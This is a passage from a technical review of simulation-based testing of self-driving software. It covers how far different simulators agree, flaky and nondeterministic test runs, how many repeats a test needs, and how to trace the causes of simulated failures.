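For PreScan's scenarios, observed agreement (*p*) is 0.53 and agreement expected by chance (*c*) is 0.47, so kappa is 0.11, barely better than chance. For Pro-SiVIC's scenarios, kappa is 0.88. A researcher who had rerun only one simulator's scenarios in the other would have reported either that the simulators hardly agree or that they agree very well, depending on which scenarios were rerun.

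Borg and colleagues don't establish why the two directions differ so much. The way they chose the scenarios explains part of the disagreement. Each search looked for the closest encounters in its own simulator, so statistical regression would make some of them milder in the other. Nearly the same number of scenarios stopped being dangerous in each direction, but 106 of the 125 from PreScan had been violations, compared with 24 of the 124 from Pro-SiVIC. The simulators might agree more or less often on scenarios drawn at random, so neither 34% nor 90% is a general rate of agreement between the two products.

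It also isn't obvious what counts as the same test. The researchers gave both simulators the same five numbers, but if the pedestrian accelerates slightly faster in one simulator, the car may hit her in one and miss her by 2 metres in the other. PeVi then faces two different encounters. An engineer could instead adjust the starting position until the pedestrian and the car arrive together in both simulators, but then PeVi would face the same encounter with different inputs. In the SimFusion experiments, Sorokin and colleagues checked that the pedestrian followed matching paths in both simulators before comparing verdicts on emergency braking.

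Two simulators can also give the same result in most tests mainly because the tests are easy. The two SimFusion simulators gave the same result for most scenarios, but nearly all of those were scenarios that the software passed. Only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both simulators, which is fewer than one in ten of those that failed in at least one.

### What collisions measure

The car hit the pedestrian in 396 of the PreScan scenarios and 345 of the Pro-SiVIC scenarios, but PeVi missed pedestrians slightly more often in Pro-SiVIC. The collision count is a poor measure of PeVi's performance because the search was directing the car and the pedestrian towards each other, and PeVi never brakes, so it could not prevent a collision.

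Detection is a better measure, but it leaves out timing. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 30 metres before braking and 29 metres while braking, so a warning less than about 3 seconds before impact comes too late for the car to stop. Borg and colleagues point out that the time between detection and collision matters for this reason, but they count a detection half a second before impact the same as one three seconds before it.

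### One shared diagnosis

Engineers run such tests partly to learn when a system fails. The researchers trained a decision tree on each simulator's 400 scenarios. The tree repeatedly splits the data by simple conditions, such as "car faster than 19 m/s", until it separates the violations from the other scenarios as well as it can.

The two trees linked violations to different conditions. In PreScan, 181 of the 229 violations happened with the car above 68 km/h. In Pro-SiVIC, most violations happened when the pedestrian's direction was at least about 100° and she moved faster than about 1.2 m/s. An engineer using only PreScan would have investigated car speed first, while one using only Pro-SiVIC would have looked at the direction of crossing. The results also differed over narrower ranges. For example, many Pro-SiVIC violations happened at car speeds between 15 and 17 m/s, but PreScan showed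 no such cluster.

The only diagnosis that both simulators supported was that PeVi fails at 72 km/h and above, where every scenario from either search was a violation. This is good evidence of a weakness at high speed, but the search had already selected these scenarios as dangerous, so it doesn't mean that PeVi misses every pedestrian at 72 km/h.

### Which measurements carried over

Of the three quantities that the search minimised, the distance from the warning area to the pedestrian was the most consistent. It differed by at most 1 metre in 87% of the scenarios rerun in PreScan. The distance from the car was also fairly consistent, although it differed by at least 4 or 5 metres in about 15% of the reruns.

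Time to collision was much less consistent. It differed by about 3.5 seconds or more in 49% of the scenarios rerun in PreScan and 30% of those rerun in Pro-SiVIC. PeVi's software records 4 seconds if the sensor doesn't register the pedestrian or if she stays far away throughout. A difference near 4 seconds therefore usually means that the pedestrian came close and was registered in one simulator but not in the other.

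The researchers recommend that a search rely on quantities that depend as little as possible on a simulator's internals, particularly its sensor models. They expect that dropping time to collision would make the results more consistent, though they didn't test this. Their advice suits an engineer who wants scenarios that carry over between simulators, but it is riskier for finding failures. A distance can be consistent across simulators simply because it doesn't depend on the sensors. PeVi does depend on them, so an engineer needs to know if the simulators model them differently.

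### How far the design supports the conclusions

Borg and colleagues defend the internal validity of their study by pointing to its controls. They used the same system and search settings in each simulator, made the scenes as similar as they could, and repeated runs to deal with lost messages. They say they were studying the remaining differences inside the simulators, such as camera optics and sensor resolution, rather than controlling for them.

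That defence is reasonable if the claim is that switching from one complete set-up to the other changes many verdicts. It doesn't support a claim about which part of the set-up was responsible, because the pedestrian's appearance, the car's movement, the sensors and the message channel all changed together. Some of the disagreement may also be random variation that would appear within one simulator.

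The licences also forced the researchers to run the simulators on different computers, which they consider harmless because they didn't compare speed. That seems right for PreScan, but in the Pro-SiVIC set-up messages went missing because a program couldn't keep up, so a faster computer might have lost fewer. The 20 repeats are therefore important to the comparison.

On external validity, the researchers say they have no evidence about more complex scenes, although they expect the discrepancies to persist there. They also don't claim that other simulators, such as CARLA, would differ by the same amount. They recommend that engineers use several simulators and mainly analyse the results that hold in more than one. They argue that if a system's performance doesn't carry over to another simulator, it would be "overly optimistic" to expect it to carry over to the real world. This is a good argument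 against trusting one simulator blindly, but if PreScan and Pro-SiVIC disagree about a test, PreScan may be the accurate one, and its result would then hold on the road despite not holding in Pro-SiVIC.

### Digital siblings

A carmaker can develop a digital twin, a detailed software replica of one particular vehicle, but this is expensive and can take years. Outside testing firms often have to use general-purpose simulators instead. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) proposed that these firms use two such simulators, called digital siblings, and combine the results to predict what a digital twin would show.

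Their siblings were BeamNG and Udacity. BeamNG models a car as many small masses joined by springs, so the body can deform, while Udacity treats the car's parts as rigid. The systems under test were three neural networks that steer a car from camera images: Dave-2, Chauffeur and Epoch. The test was to follow a winding two-lane road at up to 30 km/h, and a run failed if the car left its lane. The procedure had four steps:

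1. A search algorithm generated difficult roads separately in each simulator, 10,260 in total.
2. The researchers ran each simulator's roads in the other one as well.
3. They grouped the roads by number of bends and sharpest curvature, and computed the share of failures in each group for each simulator.
4. They multiplied the two shares to get a combined score for the group.

Multiplying the two simulators' failure rates gives a high combined score only if the car fails often in both. Roads with three bends and a curvature of 0.25 caused some failures in Udacity but none in BeamNG, so their combined score was zero. They caused no failures in the twin either. On roads with one bend and a curvature of 0.23, the car always failed in both simulators, which gave a score of 1, but it failed only half the time in the twin. The score is better at ranking groups of roads than at estimating how often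 the car will fail, because a group on which the car fails half the time in both simulators scores only 0.25.

To check the method, Biagiola and colleagues ran all the roads in a digital twin of the Donkey Car, a radio-controlled car at one-sixteenth scale. They trained each network in two versions, one on plain simulator images and one on images that another network had translated to look like photographs. The figures below are correlations between the failure shares in each simulator and those in the twin, where 1 would be a perfect match:

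| Network and training images | BeamNG alone | Udacity alone | Siblings combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2, simulator images | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Chauffeur, simulator images | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Epoch, simulator images | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Dave-2, photo-like images | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Chauffeur, photo-like images | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Epoch, photo-like images | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
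| Average | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

Combining the two simulators gave the highest correlation with the twin's failures in four of the six cases, but on average it was hardly better than BeamNG alone, and in one case it was worse than either simulator. When the researchers predicted the twin's failures from how far the car strayed from the lane centre, instead of from simulated failures, the combined correlation was lower than BeamNG's in all six cases. The main benefit of using both simulators is protection against choosing the worse one. Nobody knew before the experiment that BeamNG would be the better predictor, and a firm that had picked Udacity would usually have done worse than one that used both.

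Combining simulators helps most when they err in opposite directions. On single images, the Dave-2 network made smaller steering errors in BeamNG than in the twin and larger ones in Udacity, so pooling the errors from BeamNG and Udacity gave a distribution closer to the twin's.

### The cost of counting only shared failures

Digital siblings report a failure only if both simulators produce it. Biagiola and colleagues justify this by the limited budget for tests with physical cars, which they don't want to waste on false alarms. The rule has a cost, and a hypothetical case shows how large it can be. Suppose each of two simulators misses 20% of the physical car's failures and wrongly fails 10% of the roads that the physical car handles, and suppose their errors are unrelated:

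| Rule for reporting a failure | Physical failures missed | Good roads wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|
| One simulator only | 20% | 10% |
| Both simulators must fail | 36% | 1% |
| Either simulator may fail | 4% | 19% |

An engineer who can run only ten track tests and wants most of them to reveal real defects should choose scenarios that the car fails in both simulators. When deciding whether a car is safe enough for the road, the engineer should take a failure in either simulator seriously, since a missed defect may kill someone. In the PeVi experiment, requiring failure in both simulators would have set aside 151 of PreScan's 229 violations, including 45 in which the encounter was still dangerous in the other simulator and only the detection differed.

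### Searching in several simulators at once

With digital siblings, each search runs in a single simulator, so it can spend hours refining roads that cause problems only there. MultiSim, which Sorokin and colleagues describe in *Simulator Ensembles*, runs every candidate road in two simulators during the search. It favours roads that take the car far from the lane centre in both simulators, by similar distances, and that differ from earlier roads. A road counts as a failure if the car strays more than 2.2 metres from the lane centre in both simulators.

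The researchers tested three lane-keeping networks: DAVE-2; ViT, which is transformer-based; and TCP, which also uses planned waypoints. They used every pairing of the BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey Car simulators. To check the failures from each pair, they ran each selected road five times in the third simulator and called a failure valid only if it occurred in all five runs. Failures from a search in one simulator had to recur in both of the others.

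On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, against 65% for digital siblings and 47% for searches in one simulator. Some of this advantage comes from MultiSim's design, because its failures have already occurred in two of the three simulators before they are checked and only need to occur in the third. The number of valid failures each method finds in the same time is a fairer comparison, and those results are mixed. For DAVE-2, a search in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair, but it also found many invalid ones that someone would have to sort out afterwards. For TCP, the best pairs found significantly more valid failures than any single simulator.

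The best pair of simulators for predicting failures in a third depended on the driving system. Tests in Udacity confirmed 99% of the failures selected with BeamNG and Donkey for DAVE-2 and 98% for ViT, but only 26% for TCP. The best pair for TCP was BeamNG and Udacity, with 80% confirmed. An engineer who finds that two simulators predict a third for one system therefore can't assume that they will for a new one.

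Even the 99% is weaker evidence than it seems. Sorokin and colleagues noticed that the simulated car in Udacity could not steer as sharply as the others. They suggest that this explains both why many failures occurred only in Udacity and why Udacity seemed reliable when they used it to check failures. A car that struggles on sharp bends will reproduce almost any failure found on one, including some that a better car would avoid.

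A neural network that steers by camera may fail in a new simulator simply because the graphics are unfamiliar. TCP, which was trained in CARLA, failed consistently in all three of the other simulators, so the researchers retrained it on more than 62,000 samples from them. Retraining made the comparison possible, but it changed the system under test. It also meant that the network had been trained on data from the simulator that later served as the independent check.

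### Predicting where simulators will disagree

Running every test in two simulators takes a lot of computing time, so Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a road's shape whether the simulators would disagree, and skipped roads where disagreement seemed likely. For TCP this doubled the average number of valid failures per search, from about 4 to 8. For DAVE-2 and ViT it made little difference. The roads with predicted disagreements lay mostly between the groups that the car handled and the groups on which it failed. This makes sense, since a small difference between simulators is enough to change the result when the car is close to the edge of its lane. But a search that skips these roads can't precisely locate the limits of what the system can handle.

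SimFusion uses a similar prediction to save computing time. It runs a scenario in the simple simulator if a classifier expects the detailed one to agree, and otherwise in the detailed one. In the same search time, it found on average 2.1 times as many failures, all confirmed in the detailed simulator, as searches that used only the detailed one. Sorokin and colleagues then took a sample of tests that had passed in the simple simulator and ran them in the detailed one for the first time. There, 20% of the emergency braking tests and 16% of the highway driving tests failed. SimFusion finds many failures quickly, but a pass in the simple simulator is poor evidence that the software is safe, even when the classifier expects the two simulators to agree.

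### Why agreement doesn't vouch for a real car

If a test always has the same result with the physical car but opposite results in two simulators, one of the simulators must be wrong. Simulators that agree can still both be wrong.

How much agreement is worth depends on how much the simulators' errors have in common. Suppose each of two simulators gives the wrong verdict about the physical car in 20% of tests. If the errors are unrelated, both are right in 64% of tests and both are wrong in 4%, so they agree in 68%, and about 6% of the shared verdicts are wrong. Now suppose that half of each simulator's errors come from something both leave out, such as glare on wet asphalt:

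| Source of the errors | Simulators agree | Shared verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All separate | 68% | 6% |
| Half shared | 82% | 14% |
| All shared | 100% | 20% |

The more errors two simulators share, the more often they agree and the less informative their agreement is. If they share all their errors, the second simulator adds no information. An engineer who sees only how often they agree can't tell whether they share all their errors or are both accurate.

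There are good reasons to expect different simulators to share errors. Udacity and the Donkey Car simulator both run on the Unity game engine and both treat the car as a rigid body. The sibling and MultiSim experiments used the same asphalt road on the same green plane in every simulator. This made the comparison fairer, but it also meant that no simulator would expose a problem with snow or shadows. Developers of different products may also find the same things hard to model. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reports that practitioners cited differences in reflections, materials and sensor behaviour as reasons why simulated scenarios diverge from reality.

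The published evidence doesn't close this gap. Biagiola and colleagues compared their digital siblings with the digital twin of a toy-sized car, which is itself a simulator. Earlier work found the twin's steering statistically indistinguishable from the physical toy car's, but that is little evidence about a full-sized vehicle. Sorokin and colleagues define a valid failure as one that occurs in all three simulators, so "valid" in their results means that the simulators agree. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed both methods and concluded that, despite their benefits, they don't establish that agreement between simulators implies agreement with physical outcomes. They call for comparisons with an independent reference, which ultimately means tests with physical vehicles.

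Failures that occur in several simulators are worth investigating first, because a fault in any one simulator is less likely to have caused them. They are more useful the more the simulators differ, so an engineer choosing a second simulator should prefer one with a different physics engine and different sensor models over the one that is easiest to connect. Engineers often can't tell from the outside how much two simulators differ, particularly with commercial products. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore ask developers to document their models' assumptions and the components their simulators share with others.

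## Measuring how much repeated runs differ

Two simulators can give different results on the same test by chance. Suppose a pedestrian scenario fails in 30% of runs in each simulator. An engineer who runs it once in each will get different results 42% of the time, even though the failure rates are the same. Before she can attribute a changed result to a simulator, a road or a software version, she has to know how much results vary between runs of an unchanged test.

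### Why identical inputs can give different results

Many driving simulators run on game engines, the software that computes motion and graphics in video games. CARLA, for example, uses Unreal Engine. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* that game developers care about speed and have little reason to make a game play out identically twice.

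One cause of variation is thread scheduling. An engine splits its work into threads that run on several processor cores at once, and the operating system decides when each thread runs. That decision depends on what else the computer is doing, so the order of calculations can change between runs. Because computers round numbers, a different order can give a different result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Rounding alone doesn't make runs differ, because adding the same numbers in the same order always gives the same rounding error.

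Variable time steps are another cause. Games often set the length of the next step to the time the computer spent on the last frame, so a busy computer takes longer steps and computes different motion. If a simulator treats speed as constant within each step, a car braking at 7 m/s² from 20 m/s stops about half a metre later with steps of 0.1 seconds than with steps of 0.05 seconds. Engineers can avoid this by fixing the step length.

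Message timing can make repeated runs differ because the driving software is usually a separate program. In asynchronous mode the simulator doesn't wait for it, so a brake command may take effect a step earlier or later. In synchronous mode the simulator waits at every step, which also prevents the kind of message loss that Borg and colleagues had with Pro-SiVIC.

Sensor images can also differ between runs. An engine may load surface textures at different speeds, and Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) noticed in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that both CARLA and BeamNG add random noise to camera images.

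Simulators also use random numbers for traffic and weather. A random number generator produces the same sequence each time it starts from the same number, called a seed, but testers have to set the seed everywhere the simulation uses random numbers. CARLA, for instance, picks a random model for each surrounding vehicle unless the tester specifies one. A simulator can also carry over state from the previous test. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) found in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* that MetaDrive, a lightweight open-source simulator, didn't reset properly between scenarios until they explicitly reinitialised it.

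### The spread of vehicle paths in CARLA

Chance and colleagues measured how far vehicles stray from their average path when nothing in the test changes. They staged six encounters at a T-junction in CARLA between cars and pedestrians that followed fixed routes. They ran each encounter 1,000 times in synchronous mode, with a fixed step of 0.05 seconds. They also ran other programs alongside the simulator to load the processor and graphics card up to 95%.

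The researchers logged each road user's position every 0.1 seconds of simulated time and calculated its standard deviation across the runs. The figures below are the largest standard deviation for any road user at any moment. The researchers accepted a standard deviation of up to 1 centimetre, because a tolerance of 1 metre would not distinguish a collision from a near miss.

| Encounter | All results | Before any collision, load at most 75% |
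|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Car hits pedestrian, second car nearby | 59 cm | Practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without collision | Practically zero | Practically zero |

The large deviations between runs came after collisions. After a car hit the pedestrian, its path varied widely, and about five seconds later so did the path of the second car, which had not hit anyone. Without a collision, deviations stayed within 1 centimetre up to about 75% load and exceeded 1 centimetre at higher loads.

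Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the variation at 75% load but didn't remove it. Tying the programs to single processor cores gave only a 2% improvement, and in an earlier trial Unreal Engine's own determinism settings made no significant difference. Chance and colleagues therefore recommend stopping a test at the first collision and keeping the load at or below 75%. Running several copies of a simulator on one computer to save time may make results less repeatable. The 75% figure applies to one computer and one version of CARLA, so the researchers advise others to repeat the procedure on their own equipment, changing one suspected source of variation at a time.

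The choice of 1,000 repeats was based on a trial in which 997 of 1,000 runs were virtually identical and three strayed by more than 10 centimetres. At that rate, a set of 100 runs has a 74% chance of containing no stray run. Standard deviations can also conceal such runs. If three runs in 1,000 are 10 centimetres off and the rest are identical, the standard deviation is about 0.55 centimetres, which is within the tolerance. The largest deviation in any single run is therefore also worth recording.

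This experiment did not include a driving system. When one controls the vehicle, a difference of a centimetre can change a decision, such as whether to brake or swerve.

### How often verdicts change

A flaky test's verdict changes between runs with the same inputs. Amini and colleagues looked for flaky tests in five set-ups, two in BeamNG and three in CARLA. They generated 1,000 random tests for each set-up, or 100 for the slowest, and ran each test ten times, for a total of 41,000 simulations. In all but the simplest set-up, they judged every run by four rules: stay in the lane, keep clear of other vehicles, keep clear of fixed objects, and reach the destination.

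Osikowicz and colleagues also ran each test ten times, in CARLA and MetaDrive, but they compared the number of times the car broke each rule. By their definition, a test is flaky if the car hits one vehicle in the first run and two in the second, even though the test fails both times. *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, repeated the work with a newer version of CARLA and more scenarios.

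| Study | Simulator and driving software | Tests | Flaky tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, built-in autopilot | 1,000 | 4–16%, depending on the rule |
| | CARLA, Pylot (several neural networks plus a conventional controller) | 1,000 | 0–6% |
| | CARLA, TransFuser (one neural network) | 100 | 0–40% |
| | BeamNG, built-in driver, town with traffic | 1,000 | 23–74% |
| | BeamNG, built-in driver, lane keeping on an empty road | 1,000 | 1% |
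| Osikowicz and colleagues, first study | CARLA, TransFuser++ | 128 | 31% |
| | MetaDrive, its own trained driver | 200 | 0% |
| Osikowicz and colleagues, second study | CARLA, TransFuser++ | 220 | 44% |
| | MetaDrive, its own trained driver | 1,000 | 0.3% |

The two BeamNG rows are the best evidence that simple scenes reduce flakiness, since both use the same simulator and driver. Amini and colleagues also conclude that CARLA is less flaky than BeamNG, but the evidence for this is weaker because each simulator used its own autopilot. The comparison between CARLA and MetaDrive has the same weakness.

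*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2022) presents SDC-Scissor, a tool that predicts which lane-keeping tests are worth running. Birchler's team tested it in BeamNG on single flat roads in sunshine. According to Amini and colleagues, 1% to 5% of the tests were flaky, and Birchler's team excluded them. Excluding flaky tests makes the remaining results repeatable, but it tends to remove borderline cases, as does skipping roads on which simulators disagree.

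Repeated runs can differ and still produce the same violations. In the second study by Osikowicz and colleagues, repeated runs of all 220 CARLA scenarios diverged, 217 of them within the first three sensor readings, or about 0.15 seconds. The researchers suspect the cause is how the simulator sets up each scenario. Still, 124 of the 220 scenarios produced the same violations in all ten runs. The study also reports that the similarity between runs falls below 10% after 12 seconds, but small differences can produce this result. The measure multiplies together the similarities of every sensor reading and driving command, about 480 values by then, so an average similarity of 99.5% each is enough to bring the product below 10%.

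Some of the flakiness came from the scoring. In one scenario in the first study, the car drove through a street barrier in every run, but CARLA counted between zero and five collisions. In other cases, the events themselves differed between runs. In one motorway scenario, another car sometimes got ahead of the car under test before cutting in, causing a severe crash, and sometimes stayed behind and caused a milder one.

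Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky CARLA tests to see whether the odd runs were simulator errors. In one test, the streets vanished beneath the car. In 11, vehicles behaved erratically, for example by spinning round. The other 28 showed ordinary differences, such as a collision in some runs and not in others. They would discard only the test with the vanishing streets, which was physically impossible.

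### How many repeats a test needs

If a scenario fails in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, it passes *n* runs in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 10, this is 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35. A scenario that fails one time in ten therefore has a 35% chance of looking perfectly safe after ten runs. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing one failure, an engineer needs

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

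For *p* = 0.1 the answer is 28.4, so she needs 29 runs.

| Scenario fails in | Chance of passing ten runs in a row | Runs for a 95% chance of one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of runs | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

The same formula also gives an upper limit on a scenario's failure rate when every run passes. At 95% confidence, the limit is about 26% after ten runs and 1% after 299. The flakiness studies stopped at ten runs, so they probably missed some scenarios that rarely fail or rarely pass, and their percentages are more likely too low than too high.

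Osikowicz and colleagues suggest running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before the main experiment, and adding runs if the results vary. This is a reasonable way to learn whether a simulator is flaky at all, but ten runs are too few to rule out flakiness in any one scenario.

The weak assumption is that the repeats are independent. If the engineer runs all 29 repeats on an idle computer and the failure occurs only under heavy load, she may never see it. She should spread the repeats over the machines and loads she will use for the actual tests.

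### Searching and debugging with flaky tests

If a dangerous scenario happens to go safely in one run, a search algorithm can be led away from it. Amini and colleagues compared two random searches of 1,000 tests each. One ran each test once, and the other ran each test ten times and kept the worst score. In the BeamNG town, the first search found 240 tests with lane-rule violations, and the second found 669.

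The comparison shows that a single run is a poor basis for calling a test safe. It doesn't show that rerunning tests is a better use of computer time than trying new ones, because the second search used ten times as many simulations. At the first search's rate, 10,000 single runs would have found about 2,400 failing tests.

The results for CARLA's autopilot are harder to explain. The ten-run search found 645 tests in which the car came too close to another vehicle, while the single-run search found none. But in the earlier experiment, the verdict on this rule changed between runs in only 66 of 1,000 tests. If the search tests were similar to those, most of the 645 should have failed in every run, and a single run would have caught them.

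To save reruns, Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict, from a test's settings and the scores of one run, whether its scores would vary noticeably between runs. In the three set-ups they tried, at least 89% of the tests the classifiers flagged did vary, and the classifiers caught at least 76% of those that did. Running each test twice and comparing the scores caught a smaller share of the varying tests, at 37% for CARLA's autopilot, 44% for Pylot and 71% for BeamNG.

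A search that reran only the flagged tests needed between 3,600 and 4,400 simulations instead of 10,000. It found worse driving than the single-run search, though not quite as bad as the driving found by the full ten-run search. However, the training data for each classifier took 10,000 simulations, and a classifier may not work for another simulator or driving system. An engineer would have to reuse it for at least two searches before it saved any time.

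Flaky failures also make debugging harder. In delta debugging, a program removes parts of a failing test and keeps each smaller version that still fails, so that there is less to inspect. Suppose the failure occurs in 30% of runs. After the program cuts an irrelevant part, a single run will pass 70% of the time, and the program will wrongly restore that part. If the program runs the test ten times after each cut, the chance that all ten pass is about 3%.

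In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) shorten failing tests and run each shortened test repeatedly to check how often the original failure still occurs. They group failures by type so they don't mistake a new kind of failure for the original. This is slow, so their faster versions accept a promising cut provisionally and undo it if later runs contradict it. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the full ones, which the researchers attribute to removing events that only added random variation. They tried the method on an elevator controller, a small wheeled robot and a robot arm, so its value for road vehicles is still unknown.

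### Comparing two software versions

Flakiness is also a problem when an engineer wants to know whether a new software version is safer. One run of each version in each scenario would mix the effect of the software with chance. In this made-up example, she runs both versions 20 times in each of eight scenarios, 320 runs in total:

| Scenario | Failures, old version | Failures, new version | Change in failure rate |
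|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 points |
| B | 2 | 1 | −5 |
| C | 5 | 3 | −10 |
| D | 8 | 4 | −20 |
| E | 12 | 9 | −15 |
| F | 16 | 11 | −25 |
| G | 20 | 17 | −15 |
| H | 1 | 3 | +10 |
| **Average rate** | **40%** | **30%** | **−10** |

The runs are paired because both versions were tested in each scenario. The eight changes have a standard deviation of 11.3 points. Dividing by √8 gives a standard error of 4.0 points, and multiplying by 2.36, the value from the *t* distribution for eight pairs, gives a margin of 9.5. She can report that the new version's failure rate is 10 points lower, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 19.5.

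If she had tested the old version on eight scenarios and the new version on eight different ones, and got the same failure rates, the interval would run from 46 points better to 26 points worse. Scenarios A and G differ far more from each other than the two versions do, and pairing removes the differences between scenarios from the comparison.

An engineer can also pair runs of the two versions by using the same seeds. Each pair then starts with the same traffic, though the traffic may diverge once the two cars drive differently. The engineer should also alternate between versions on the same computer, so that changes in its workload affect both equally.

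Osikowicz and colleagues recommend ten runs per scenario and a statistical test such as Mann–Whitney U, which assesses whether one set of results tends to be higher than another. An interval is more useful here because it also gives the size of the improvement.

Whether to add repeats or scenarios depends on the claim. With *s* scenarios and *r* runs of each version per scenario, the standard error of the average change is

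√((*B* + *N*/*r*) / *s*)

where *N* is the variance from chance in one pair of runs and *B* is how much the true effect varies between scenarios. More repeats shrink only *N*/*r*. If the true effect varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, eight scenarios leave a standard error of at least 3.5 points, however often she runs them. With the amount of chance variation in the table, 320 runs spread over eight scenarios would give a standard error of 5.3 points, and the same 320 runs over 80 scenarios would give 4.2. Many repeats of a few scenarios are better for an engineer who cares about those particular scenarios, for instance because a regulation lists them.

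### Exact repetition and the variation of real driving

Engineers like deterministic tests because a failure that recurs exactly is much easier to debug. But with a fixed seed, the test runs only one of the many ways the scenario could unfold. If the scenario fails for 10% of seeds, there is a 90% chance that the engineer's seed is one that passes. The test will then pass every night, and 1,000 identical passes provide no more information than one.

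A fixed seed can mislead a tester after a software update. If the updated program uses one extra random number, the surrounding traffic may behave differently from then on, and a test may start to fail for reasons unrelated to driving quality.

It is better to make each run repeatable, use many seeds, and record the seed with every result. The engineer can then replay any failure exactly and still see how results vary across seeds. Osikowicz and colleagues distinguish intentional randomness, such as drivers who choose among several actions, from unintentional randomness, such as the order in which threads run.

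When a tester randomly varies a scenario between runs, the failure rate depends on the ranges she chose. If her simulated pedestrians always cross without hesitating, no seed will produce one who stops halfway. Accidental variation predicts failures on the road even less well, because there is no particular reason to expect a car that crashes in 10% of runs when the computer is busy to crash in 10% of real encounters.

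Repeating runs also reduces only random error. Suppose simulated stopping distances from 20 m/s scatter around 26 metres with a standard deviation of half a metre. The average of 25 runs has a standard error of 10 centimetres, and the average of 2,500 runs has a standard error of 1 centimetre. If the simulated brakes are 10 per cent too strong, as in the earlier example, both averages are still almost 3 metres shorter than the physical car's stopping distance.

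## Identifying what caused a simulated failure

After repeated runs have shown that a failure didn't happen by chance, an engineer still has to find its cause. A simulator records only symptoms, such as a collision or a crossed red light, and one symptom can have several causes. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes 1,000 runs of DriveFuzz, a tool that searches for driving failures. The car broke at least one rule in 169 runs, and 150 of those included a red-light violation. The count doesn't show in which runs the camera may have missed the light and in which the car may have braked too late. When the researchers checked the 169 failures by hand, they disagreed with DriveFuzz's labels in 13 and marked 19 as uncertain.

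A factor caused a failure if changing that factor alone would have prevented the failure or made it less likely.

### Changing one factor and replaying the rest

On a real road, each encounter happens once, so nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. In a simulator, an engineer can run the encounter again. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) uses CARLA to build 186 test cases, each of which runs the same world three times. In the first run, an event occurs as the car drives, such as one involving a vehicle ahead. In the second, the car follows the same path with different timing. In the third, the event never happens. The vehicles follow fixed scripts, so nothing else differs between the runs. When driving software controls the car and results vary by chance, the engineer has to compare failure rates over many seeds instead of a single pair of runs.

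Changing one factor at a time can miss a cause. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a set of test questions about cause and effect in driving, includes the case of a car waiting at a red light behind a stopped vehicle. The car stays stopped if only the light turns green or only the vehicle ahead disappears, because either obstacle is enough to stop it. The engineer has to change both at once to see that they matter.

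The same method works on parts of the software. In 2018 an automated test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona, the first such death. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) uses the crash to show how little can be concluded from the logs. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software had detected the woman but classified her as an unknown static obstacle. It planned a path around that obstacle, and the car followed the path. So detection and steering control had worked, but the fault could still lie in the classification, the prediction of her movement or the planning. In a simulator, an engineer could give the planner the pedestrian's true class and motion. If the car then stops, the classification or the prediction contributed to the crash. If it still hits her, the planner has a fault, though the perception software may have one too.

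She also has to decide how far back to restart the run. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) replaces the planner and restarts one reaction time before the failure, because an earlier restart could lead to a completely different drive. This shows whether a better planner could still have avoided the failure at that point, but it can't reveal a mistake made ten seconds earlier, such as approaching a junction too fast.

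### One change can bring others with it

As in the small PeVi study, changing the car's speed also changes when it reaches everything else in the scene. Suppose a stop line is 210 metres from the car's starting point, and the light turns red 20 seconds into the test. At 10 m/s, the car is 10 metres from the line when the light changes. If the software takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², the car needs about 12 metres to stop, so it crosses on red. At 12 m/s, it passes the line after 17.5 seconds, while the light is still green. The engineer could wrongly conclude that driving slowly causes red-light violations.

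If she instead makes the light turn red when the car is 14 metres from the line, whatever its speed, the slower car stops 2 metres short and the faster one, which needs about 16 metres to stop, runs the light. This reverses the conclusion. She needs this second experiment to support a claim about braking, because it removes the effect of speed on arrival time.

Engineers can't directly control some variables. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (Foster, Hierons and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from CARLA. An engineer can request a certain number of pedestrians, but CARLA may place fewer because it can't put one on an occupied spot, and it doesn't log how many it placed. She also can't make the software hit another car. Runs are slow too, taking 13 minutes on average in this study and over two hours at the longest. An engineer may therefore have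 to look for causes in runs that she didn't design as an experiment.

### Causal graphs, confounding and adjustment

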